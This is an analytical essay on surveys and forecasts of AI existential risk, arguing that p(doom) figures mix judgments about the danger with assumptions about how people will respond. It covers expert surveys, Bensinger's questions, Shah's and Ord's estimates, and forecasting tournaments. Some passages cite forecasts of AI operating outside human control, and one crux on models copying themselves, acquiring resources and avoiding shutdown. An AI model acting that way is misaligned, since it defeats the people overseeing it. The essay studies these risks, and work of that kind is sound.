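*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did add an assumption about the response. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In March 2026 he gave a talk of about 13 minutes on the book at Harvard. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The audience answered the same short questionnaire before and after the event.

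The first question copied the AI Impacts wording on future AI advances and added a bracketed sentence telling people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Kestin and Soares could match both completed questionnaires for 89 of the roughly 180 people in the room.

Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, which Kestin and Soares coded as 50%. Afterwards it was in the 60–80% range, coded as 70%. This 20-point rise overstates the change, because it came from the median crossing from one range into the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. About 61% of the 89 people chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

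The audience's 50% may differ from the 5% in the 2023 survey of researchers for reasons other than the added sentence, so the data can't show that people think the risk is ten times higher if nobody intervenes. The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book whose title predicts that everyone will die, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Most were not AI researchers. They picked a range, whereas the researchers typed a number, and they answered more than two years later, after AI had improved a great deal. Kestin and Soares list all of these differences alongside the added sentence, and say only that the sentence may have pushed estimates up.

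The event caused the rise from 50% to 70%, perhaps with some social pressure from having just listened to the author. The rise doesn't show anything about the sentence, because people saw the sentence both times.

To isolate the effect of the wording, Kestin and Soares would have had to give a randomly chosen half of the audience the question without the added sentence. The plain question roughly measures the expected outcome and the modified one roughly measures default risk, so the difference between them is the preventable risk multiplied by the response probability. Even with random assignment, a gap of ten points could mean that people consider outside intervention certain and expect it to remove ten points of risk, or that they give it a one-in-five chance and expect it to remove fifty.

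The added sentence also allows for a company's own safety work, because it excludes only "external" intervention, such as a law or a treaty. A person who trusts the companies could therefore assume no government action and still answer "under 5%".

One of Kestin and Soares's caveats is that AI researchers' intuitions about how tractable alignment is could bias their estimates downwards. But an expected outcome already takes into account the solutions a person expects, so these intuitions belong in an estimate of it. They would be a bias only if the question were about what happens when nobody tries to solve alignment, and the 2023 survey didn't specify which of these respondents should estimate.

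### What agreement items measure

Many surveys ask people how much they agree with a statement, rather than asking for a probability. Such questions are easier to answer, and they let surveyors ask about remedies as well as dangers. But people can agree with the same statement for very different reasons.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or experience in machine learning. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both items, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible. A civil engineer can think the public exaggerates the danger of bridges collapsing and still want every bridge designer to be concerned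 about it. The 77% figure could easily be misreported as "three quarters of experts fear catastrophe".

Two other statements in Field's survey are more closely related to tractability. About 35% of respondents agreed that people can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, and 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. The first is a claim that an effective countermeasure already exists. Field found that people who believed it also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. Some sceptics' low estimates of catastrophic risk may therefore depend partly on confidence in the off switch, and they would have reason to raise those estimates if they learned that the switch is unreliable.

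The safety researchers in the sample strongly disagreed with the statement about the off switch, averaging 1.29 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, compared with 2.93 for academics. There were only about ten safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme, and about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. The correlations are suggestive, but the group averages are weak evidence.

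Field also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, with options from "never" to as fast as possible. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". That answer doesn't show whether they think a delay would make the technology much safer or simply see no reason to hurry.

A team at University College London ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers online. They criticise the AI Impacts surveys for treating researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge, which they think hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. Grace in turn criticises their response rate, which Grace puts at 4% and they put at 7.6%. Both figures are right, because 7.6% of the 99,516 people contacted started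 the survey and about 4% ended up in the final data.

The London team asked people to write down the one thing that worries them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, drew a strong conclusion in the title of an article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

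The question doesn't support that conclusion. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance and large-scale fraud a 95% chance may well name fraud as the main worry. So the 3% is compatible with the AI Impacts finding that at least 38% of respondents gave a 10% chance or more to an outcome as bad as extinction. The team also counted related worries separately, with another 4% naming alignment and control and 1% naming disempowerment. The item does show that extinction is the main worry of few researchers, which is useful to know when recruiting them to work on it. It can't show whether the others think the risk is small, or large but impossible to change, because people who hold the second view might name a problem they can fix instead.

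One item in the same survey bears on how people think society should respond to AI, though it wasn't designed to measure that. About 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Anyone who thinks it is inevitable has more or less ruled out a permanent ban. People who considered it inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These may be different people, since only 5% of the group named those worries. But one person could hold both views, because someone who is sure the technology is coming may see little point in slowing down, however dangerous it is.

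Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten of all respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour. Opinion may have moved further since. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models.

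A majority for slowing down matters politically, but it doesn't show whether the people in it expect a slowdown to work. Someone who thinks a slowdown would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9% might favour it because they would lose little by it, or because it would also give workers time to adjust. Someone else might think it would cut the risk from 10% to 2% if every country joined, but oppose it because they expect China to carry on. In this example, the opponent sees far more preventable risk than the supporter does.

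### Risk, tolerance and confidence in institutions

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, came closer to asking about the separate judgments. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security professionals between April and July 2026. Most had worked in the US government, for a median of ten years. The institute recruited them through its own networks and respondents' suggestions, so they may be more interested in AI risk than their colleagues.

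The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. About one in four gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2050. The two questions measure different things, since most people who expect some loss of control don't expect a global catastrophe to follow.

The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe people would accept. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes that level as their tolerance "for continuing to pursue global AI leadership". Elsewhere the full report says that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their threshold. That is a stronger claim, because the 61% includes anyone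 whose estimate equals their threshold, such as someone who puts the risk at 1% and would accept 1%.

Knowing how much risk a person would accept gives their probability estimate some practical meaning, because it shows whether they think the present course is acceptable, though not whether there is a better one.

Some of the other questions are about countermeasures. One asked whether operators could detect and stop an AI agent that exceeded its limits and then restore safe behaviour; 48% said it depends entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. About 96% said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. When naming the biggest gaps in defences against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sum up the pattern as broad support for guardrails but low confidence that institutions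 are ready to provide them.

In the terms used here, respondents want a response but give it a low response probability. That is more than the AI Impacts surveys reveal, but the institute didn't ask how high the risk would be if institutions do act, so we can't tell how much respondents think better institutions would achieve. Without that question, the 33% is also easy to misread. A reader might take it as the danger from the technology and then add weak institutions as a further reason for alarm. If respondents were giving an overall expectation, they had already counted that weakness, so the reader would count it twice.

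## Estimates that say what human response they assume

A survey can prevent this kind of double counting by telling respondents what to assume about people's efforts. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried this in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on the long-term risks of AI. They came from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy, and a few had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four answered.

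### Bensinger's two questions

Both questions asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been. This is broader than extinction, because it includes futures in which people survive but lose most of what they might have achieved. The first asked about losses resulting from humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and the second about losses resulting from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

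Bensinger set a very high standard for "enough". He told respondents to compare our future with that of a world that makes a huge research effort but is otherwise as similar as possible. In his example, people learn to run human minds on computers, and ten thousand top researchers work together for 200 subjective years, well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The median answers were 20% to the first question and 30% to the second. The means were about 30% and 40%.

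The second answer is roughly an expected outcome for one kind of AI failure, and the first is the part of the risk that the hypothetical research effort would remove. If both answers cover the same disasters, subtracting the first from the second gives the risk under a stated response, in this case two million researcher-years of work. Taken at face value, the means imply that about 10 of the 40 points would remain, so the research would prevent roughly three quarters of the risk.

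Two of the gloomiest respondents show what the second number adds. One answered 98% and 96%, and the other 20% and 90%. Both expected AI to go badly wrong, but the first thought that enough research would prevent nearly all of the danger, and the second thought it would prevent less than a quarter. Several people explained why their two answers differed:

| First answer | Second answer | Reason given |
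|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | Technical research is necessary, but so is major effort on a much broader range of things. |
| 26% | 66% | Developers may apply a solution badly or not at all, safety may always make AI less capable and so lose out to competition, or there may be no solution. |
| 20% | 50% | Work on deployment is very important and doesn't count as technical research. |
| 15% | 50% | Human preferences may be so incoherent that no AI could ever have satisfied them robustly. |
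| 15% | 30% | The researchers may hand over a blueprint that the builders don't follow. |
| 10% | 5% | A massive research effort might also fix failures of coordination, such as those that lead to nuclear war. |

### Why the gap doesn't measure tractability

The person who answered 26% and 66% gave three reasons for the 40-point gap, each requiring a different response. If developers would ignore a good solution, a law might make them use it. If safety always makes AI less capable, competitors would have to agree to accept the loss together. If there is no solution, the only option is not to build the technology. The respondent didn't say how much of the gap each reason explains, so it could be mostly a political problem that people can solve or mostly a technical problem with no solution.

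The last row of the table has a different problem, because subtracting 10% from 5% gives an impossible remaining risk of minus 5%. The two answers must cover different disasters, as the respondent's explanation confirms. The first question includes any loss that technical safety research could have prevented, even one in which every AI system does what its users want. Someone who answered 73% and 70% gave a similar reason.

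Small differences in interpretation also greatly changed the gap between the two answers. The respondent who worried about an ignored blueprint would have given nearly the same answer to both questions if the ten thousand researchers had built the AGI themselves. Another respondent answered 10% and 50% but added that the 50% should be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading of the second question, which would shrink the gap from 40 points to 5.

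Some respondents also found it hard to imagine the research effort without imagining a different society. One, who answered 25% and 30%, reasoned that a civilisation willing to put everything on hold for this research would also accept less competitive AI systems, and that this patience would remove most of the risk. Bensinger had told respondents to suppose that nothing else changed, but this person was partly estimating the benefit of a more careful society.

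Even if everyone had read the questions the same way, the gap wouldn't show how much a realistic amount of extra effort would achieve. Two people who both answer 20% and 30% agree that two million researcher-years would remove 20 percentage points of risk. One may think that the first thousand researcher-years would remove most of that risk, and the other that the research wouldn't help until it was nearly finished. A funder who can pay for ten more researchers needs to know which of them is right.

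The risk that remains after the research may also be easy to reduce in some other way. Suppose that 60 of the 70 points that remain for the respondent who answered 20% and 90% come from futures that lack both good research and strict regulation, and that people need both to avoid disaster. Asking about research and regulation separately would make those 60 points look impossible to remove, although doing both would remove them.

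The averages also depend heavily on who replied. MIRI staff gave a mean of 80% on the second question, while people who named another organisation gave about 28%. Respondents knew that Bensinger worked at MIRI, and some may have known that he considered the risk high. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than 10% on a claim much like his first question, but only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents did. One reader warned against citing the survey as experts predicting a 30% chance of doom. The explanations are more useful than the averages because they show which obstacles respondents think research can't remove.

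### Shah's estimate without extra work by longtermists

Bensinger's respondents imagined far more effort than they expected, whereas Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gave an estimate that assumes less effort. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, Asya Bergal asked him how likely it was that things would go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah said 80 to 90%, worried that 90% was too confident, and then said it still felt more like 90%.

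The remaining 10% is a kind of default risk, but it assumes a lot of safety work. The interview's summary describes the condition as no additional intervention from "current longtermists", meaning people who give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future. Shah still expected a good deal from everyone else. He thought that AI would improve gradually, that it would cause smaller disasters before it could cause extinction, and that AI researchers would properly fix the faults they found. He pointed out that a great many researchers started working on fairness once someone noticed that AI systems were unfair. He also thought that the institutions building AI would be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

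Shah's 90% estimate that AI will be safe depends on people having time to correct problems, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the chance that AI is safe even if nobody works on safety. When he imagined AI going from below human level to far above it within a week, which would leave no time to correct anything, he put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more, though he trusted that number even less than the others.

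In an online discussion of the interview, Shah added estimates for other levels of effort. He put the overall risk at 1 in 20, assuming that longtermists' work halves the risk. If they put in more effort than he expected, the risk might be 1 in 25 or 1 in 30. If their work was very successful, it might be 1 in 1,000. He called the 1 in 20 "very made up", and said that at another time of day he might have given 80% or 95% instead of 90%.

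These numbers are rough, but they separate judgments that p(doom) combines. Shah thought longtermists could conceivably remove almost all of the 10%, but he expected them to remove about five percentage points. He thought a surprising amount of further effort would remove only one or two more, because extra work by longtermists wouldn't lead everyone else to do proportionally more and additional research would have diminishing returns. Someone who accepted Shah's numbers could call the risk almost entirely preventable and still expect only a modest benefit from doubling the effort.

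### Ord's two bullets

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, took the opposite approach in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause over the next century at about 1 in 6. An existential catastrophe means extinction or some other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. According to a note in *xrisk questions*, a data file of such estimates, the figure already allows for people taking the risks more seriously in future.

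Ord describes humanity as heading for a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He expects people to remove one before they pull the trigger, and thinks there might just be time to remove the other. With six chambers, the risk is 1 in 3 under business as usual and 1 in 6 with the response he expects. Ord could reach the lower figure by being sure of a response that halves the risk, or by giving even odds to one that eliminates it. His image of removing one bullet suggests the first.

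The two bullets cover all existential risks together. Ord estimates the risk from AI alone at about 1 in 10 by 2120. Doubling that may not give a business-as-usual figure for AI, because he may expect people to respond better to some dangers than to others.

Ord did divide his AI estimate in another way, in an interview that Aird quotes in a spreadsheet of existential risk estimates. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they then fail to stay in charge of their future, which makes 10% overall. The 20% assumes that the technology arrives, but not that people neglect the danger. Ord defends it partly by saying that people working on alignment find the problem extremely difficult, so he is taking their efforts into account.

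Shah's 10% and Ord's 20% assume different human responses. Shah's figure leaves out the extra work of longtermists, while Ord's includes whatever response he expects. To compare them, Shah first cut his own number to 5% to allow for that work, and found that he and Ord differed by about a factor of four rather than two.

### Is it better to state a condition?

Ord gave an overall expectation because he thought business-as-usual figures would have been misleading, since they would overstate the chance that a catastrophe actually happens. Shah adds that Ord considers it clearer not to assume anything, because exactly what is being assumed is usually unclear.

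The record of Shah's own estimate supports Ord on this. Bergal asked about intervention "by us", and AI Impacts' summary changed this to intervention by current longtermists. Aird wasn't sure whether Shah had meant no additional intervention or none at all. The difference matters because longtermists were already working on AI safety in 2019, and the risk might be higher if they all stopped than if they carried on at the same level.

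A commenter on Michael Aird's *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), the post that introduced the spreadsheet, argued for the other side with a story in which Alice tells Bob that there is a 5% chance everyone will die because of some danger X. Bob may decide that Alice is a crackpot, or he may accept the 5% as something that he and the rest of humanity can't change, since her estimate already accounts for everything they will do about X. If Alice instead says that there is a 10% chance everyone will die if humanity doesn't take X seriously, Bob is more likely to start thinking about X.

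Aird replied that Alice could tell Bob she expects a 5% risk, but that it would fall to 1% if people took X somewhat more seriously and below 0.1% if they took it as seriously as they should. He also pointed out that the commenter's version, a 10% risk if humanity doesn't take X seriously, is compatible with a 10% risk if it does.

Aird's second point seems decisive. Adding a condition makes an estimate clearer, but Bob needs a second estimate to compare with the first before he can tell whether a response would help. He could judge this from the 5%, 1% and 0.1% in Aird's reply, as long as Alice also explains what taking X seriously involves.

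### The conditions in Aird's database

Aird started the database because many people had relied on one informal survey from 2008 when making major decisions, and he expected them to rely on Ord's estimates in the same way. He put unconditional and conditional estimates on separate sheets. On the front sheet, last updated in May 2023, Aird warns that it is often hard to tell what an estimate refers to or what conditions the person who gave it assumed.

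A May 2020 copy of the database has four AI estimates on its conditional sheet. Three depend on what happens with the technology, such as machines reaching human level or improving very suddenly. The fourth, Shah's 10%, depends on what people do about the danger.

The 5% from Grace's 2016 survey is on the sheet for unconditional estimates, although the question told researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Another survey made a very similar assumption, and its mean of 18% is on the sheet for conditional estimates. A reader who looks only at the unconditional sheet will take the 5% as an overall forecast.

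One set of estimates in the database goes beyond stating conditions and also covers how much effort would help. In 2019 Paul Christiano guessed that failures of alignment, narrowly defined, reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%. He thought that "really nailing" some part of AI safety work could improve it by about 5%, and that one more person doing such work could easily improve it by about 1 part in 20,000, a thousandth as much. Christiano called these numbers "very made up" and said he would give different ones if asked again. Still, they measure three different things, and the third is more useful than the first to someone thinking of joining the field.

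Aird later acknowledged in a comment on *Database of existential risk estimates* that the database draws more attention to people's numbers than to their exact wording, and especially than to the context. He worried about "hedge drift", in which a claim loses its qualifications as people repeat it.

### If anyone builds it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) claims that if anyone builds superintelligence using anything like present methods and present understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The claim leaves open whether anyone will build it. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree internationally to stop the work, which would be pointless if they thought the disaster was unavoidable.

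Two people can accept this claim and still have very different p(doom)s. Suppose both think that building superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone with 98% probability, and that there is no danger if nobody builds it that way. One expects a treaty to hold and puts the chance that someone builds it this way at 10%. The other has no faith in treaties and puts that chance at 95%. Their p(doom)s are about 10% and 93%, although they agree about the technology and about how much a working treaty would achieve.

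The same reasoning helps interpret the figure of above 95% often attributed to Yudkowsky. If the catastrophe can happen only when someone builds superintelligence with inadequate methods, he must think it at least 95% likely that someone will. His number is then extreme partly because he expects so little of governments and companies. Someone who shared his view of the technology but was more hopeful about politics would give a much lower number. This fits his call for "action-conditional" estimates.

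The book's condition is about what someone builds, while the condition in Kestin and Soares's Harvard questionnaire was about whether outsiders interfere with AI companies.

Shah's interview shows where people might reject the claim itself. AI Impacts lists, among his disagreements with MIRI, his belief that AI will probably improve gradually and his greater faith in AI researchers to fix problems as they come up. If he lost that faith, his estimate of the danger should rise even if he learned nothing new about AI.

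### What lists of p(doom) leave out

Lists of experts' p(doom)s usually give a name and a number. An appendix to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists twelve people, from Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% to the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%. Yudkowsky is listed at above 95%, with no mention of who might build what, or how. Below the list, Grey and Segerie warn that time frames are missing, definitions differ, and the estimates are sensitive to assumptions about alignment and how institutions respond. These are good warnings, but they apply to the list as a whole, so a reader still can't tell which assumption belongs to which number.

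The entry for Christiano is 46%. His 2019 estimate in Aird's database was about 10%, for the share of the future's expected value lost through narrow failures of alignment. That estimate left out other ways AI could go wrong, so although he may have become far more worried, the two numbers alone don't show how much his mind changed.

Shah isn't on the list, and it would be hard to choose a number for him from his estimates of 5%, 10% and 70%. Aird also records that Shah seems to have raised the first two to about 9% and 15% in 2020, after becoming more pessimistic about sudden jumps in AI capability. Ord could be listed at 10% for AI this century, or at 20% if people create something smarter than themselves. Choosing 15% for Shah and 10% for Ord would make Shah look more worried, while choosing 9% and 20% would make Ord look more than twice as worried as Shah.

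## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Forecasting tournaments ask people to give reasons for their probability estimates, so readers have a better chance of telling whether two forecasters disagree about the danger or about what people will do. A list of p(doom) estimates omits those assumptions about other people.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament on the subject, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up its results on biological risks with the institute, the 169 participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

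### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone and explained their reasoning in writing. The organisers then grouped them into teams to discuss the questions and try to persuade one another. Each team wrote up the best argument for its median forecast and the arguments it found plausible for higher and lower figures. The published medians come from the last of the tournament's four stages, after participants had seen and debated each other's forecasts.

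Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 until 2100, so forecasters have little reason to make it carefully. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' answers and scored better the closer they came. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts in these predictions, mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters.

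The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% among experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. Participants submitted these forecasts a month before ChatGPT's release, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

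All of the tournament's forecasts are expected outcomes. Williams calls this a limitation because participants had to make their own assumptions about which policies governments would adopt. Williams suggests asking in future for the risk under different policies.

### What the written reasons show

Most arguments in the teams' rationales were about the danger itself. Forecasters disagreed about whether anyone would build sufficiently advanced AI by 2100 and whether it could kill nearly everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and several doubted that an AI system would have any reason to hunt down people in remote places. Forecasters who gave higher estimates replied that such a system might invent weapons nobody has thought of, or make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect.

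Both sides also based arguments on how they expected people to behave. One team reported that its optimists mostly expected regulation and control to develop if AI became a risk. Others thought people would never let AI control nuclear weapons. The pessimists answered that companies would put profit first, that the threat might sound too strange for people to take seriously, and that there might be time for only a few attempts at a fix.

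Nobody recorded how many percentage points each argument contributed to the forecasts, but a survey after the tournament gives some evidence. Participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. With this assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from those above because only some participants answered. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times afterwards, so different views about when the technology will arrive explain only a small part of the ratio. The rest could come from different views of how dangerous the technology would be or how well people would handle it, which the survey didn't measure separately.

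The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among several risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI one (4% against 2.13%). When the survey after the tournament asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. They may have thought that AI was the smaller risk but more neglected, so a little extra effort would go further. If so, they were making a judgment about tractability that can't be inferred from their p(doom)s.

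Thirty-eight of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports, however, that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. This is a reason to distrust low estimates of risk that depend on AI advancing slowly, but not those that depend on people responding well.

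### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument did not materially change either side's views, and that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Some readers blamed the format, since the participants had 59 questions to discuss and many had never encountered the main arguments about AI risk.

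The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and a single topic. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, mostly safety and generalist researchers, were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

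Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side in which both had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each group could explain the other's arguments well, but their forecasts remained far apart. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

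Much of the fall in the concerned group's forecasts had little to do with the sceptics. Six members lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave policy as a reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination or a slowdown now looked more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking about regulation, and said, "I did not really include this as part of my original model".

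That participant's 21% was therefore closer to a default risk, and the 18% was closer to an expected outcome. A reader who saw only the two numbers might conclude that the participant had come to see AI as less dangerous.

### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. The organisers chose 33 for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for more careful ones. Nearly all would resolve by 2030. For each crux, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the risk of existential catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues then ranked the cruxes by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. A crux scores highly if its answer is uncertain and would change the estimate a lot.

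Of the cruxes that resolve by 2030, the one that would most influence each group was about the opinions of people like themselves. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, Shah and Soares, would say their own estimates of the risk had halved. The median participant thought this 20% likely, and would lower their estimate of the risk to 6% if it happened and raise it to about 32% if it didn't. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

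These cruxes have the same ambiguity as p(doom). Christiano and Shah might halve their estimates because alignment turned out to be easy, or because governments had agreed to a strict treaty. A concerned participant who lowered their own estimate to 6% in response wouldn't know which had happened without asking.

Several other cruxes were policy responses. The table gives each group's median probability for five of them, and its median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe with and without each one. Participants gave the "with" figures, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the "without" figures from participants' other answers.

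| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk with | Concerned: risk without | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk with | Sceptics: risk without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 17% | 22.2% | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| "AI regulation" | 36% | 18% | 27.8% | 50% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
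| "Muehlhauser policies" | 65% | 20% | 22.9% | 15% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| US law requiring tests before deployment | 80% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

None of the concerned group's five most informative cruxes was a policy response. The crux about the international body ranked fifth for the sceptics, but they would gain only 0.03% as much from learning its answer as from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

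The concerned group's median risk estimate was nearly 13 percentage points lower with an enforced pause than without one, yet the pause ranked only 22nd of the 37 cruxes for them. This low rank does not show that participants thought policy was useless. One reason for it is that the group gave a pause a 5% chance, so they expected to learn little from waiting to see whether it happened. Value of information helps people decide what to watch, but someone deciding what to campaign for would care more about the 13-point difference and how hard it would be to make a pause more likely.

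The 13 points may not measure the effect of a pause. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants treated each event partly as evidence of what else had happened by 2030. New regulations, for example, might suggest that AI had become alarming.

### How much of the gap was about the response

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists how adequately society will respond to AI as one of four main sources of disagreement between the two groups. The others were how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. One sceptic complained that AI experts underrate "very good but not perfect guardrails". The sceptics also gave a median 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that by 2100 people will have developed powerful AI but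 not widely deployed it, perhaps because they decided together not to.

But the table suggests that the policies it lists explain little of the gap. The concerned group's median was about 180 times the sceptics' with the AI regulation and about 200 times without it. The sceptics' estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.14% without the regulation, and it should have risen much more if they had been counting on that regulation to keep people safe. They could still have been counting on something broader, such as companies fixing faults as they appear or governments acting after 2030.

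A harsher crux was whether AI would kill large numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, with more deaths in the second. Many sceptics did not expect AI to be that dangerous so soon, or the response to the first event to be so poor. If this happened, the sceptics' median forecast would rise to 1.3%, about thirteen times higher but still far below the concerned group's. This makes it hard to attribute the whole gap between the groups to the sceptics' faith in institutions.

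Timing seems to matter more. Both groups thought that AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work would probably exist by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that the next thousand years would bring one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a steep fall in wellbeing. Forecasters can therefore give a low probability of catastrophe this century and still worry a good deal about AI. The low probability may also reflect a belief that people have centuries to prepare, in which case it depends partly on their using that time.

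The crux that would do most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This question shows how hard it is to separate the danger from the response to it. For the pair of participants that Rosenberg and colleagues use as an example, learning the answer should close about 5% of the gap between them, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

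Most participants would be more worried if testers found these abilities. Some of the concerned group would be less worried, because the finding would show that the tests work and that the warning came in time. One thought it would make an adequate policy response more likely but also mean that dangerous AI was closer, and wrote, "I don't know how it all washes out". A sceptic expected the finding to make people work harder on alignment and guardrails. Although the question was about the abilities of AI models, several participants based their answers partly on how they expected people to respond.

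### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Its ninth wave of questions, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about catastrophic risk, and superforecasters and members of the public answered too. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the highlights.

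Experts estimated the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
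|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

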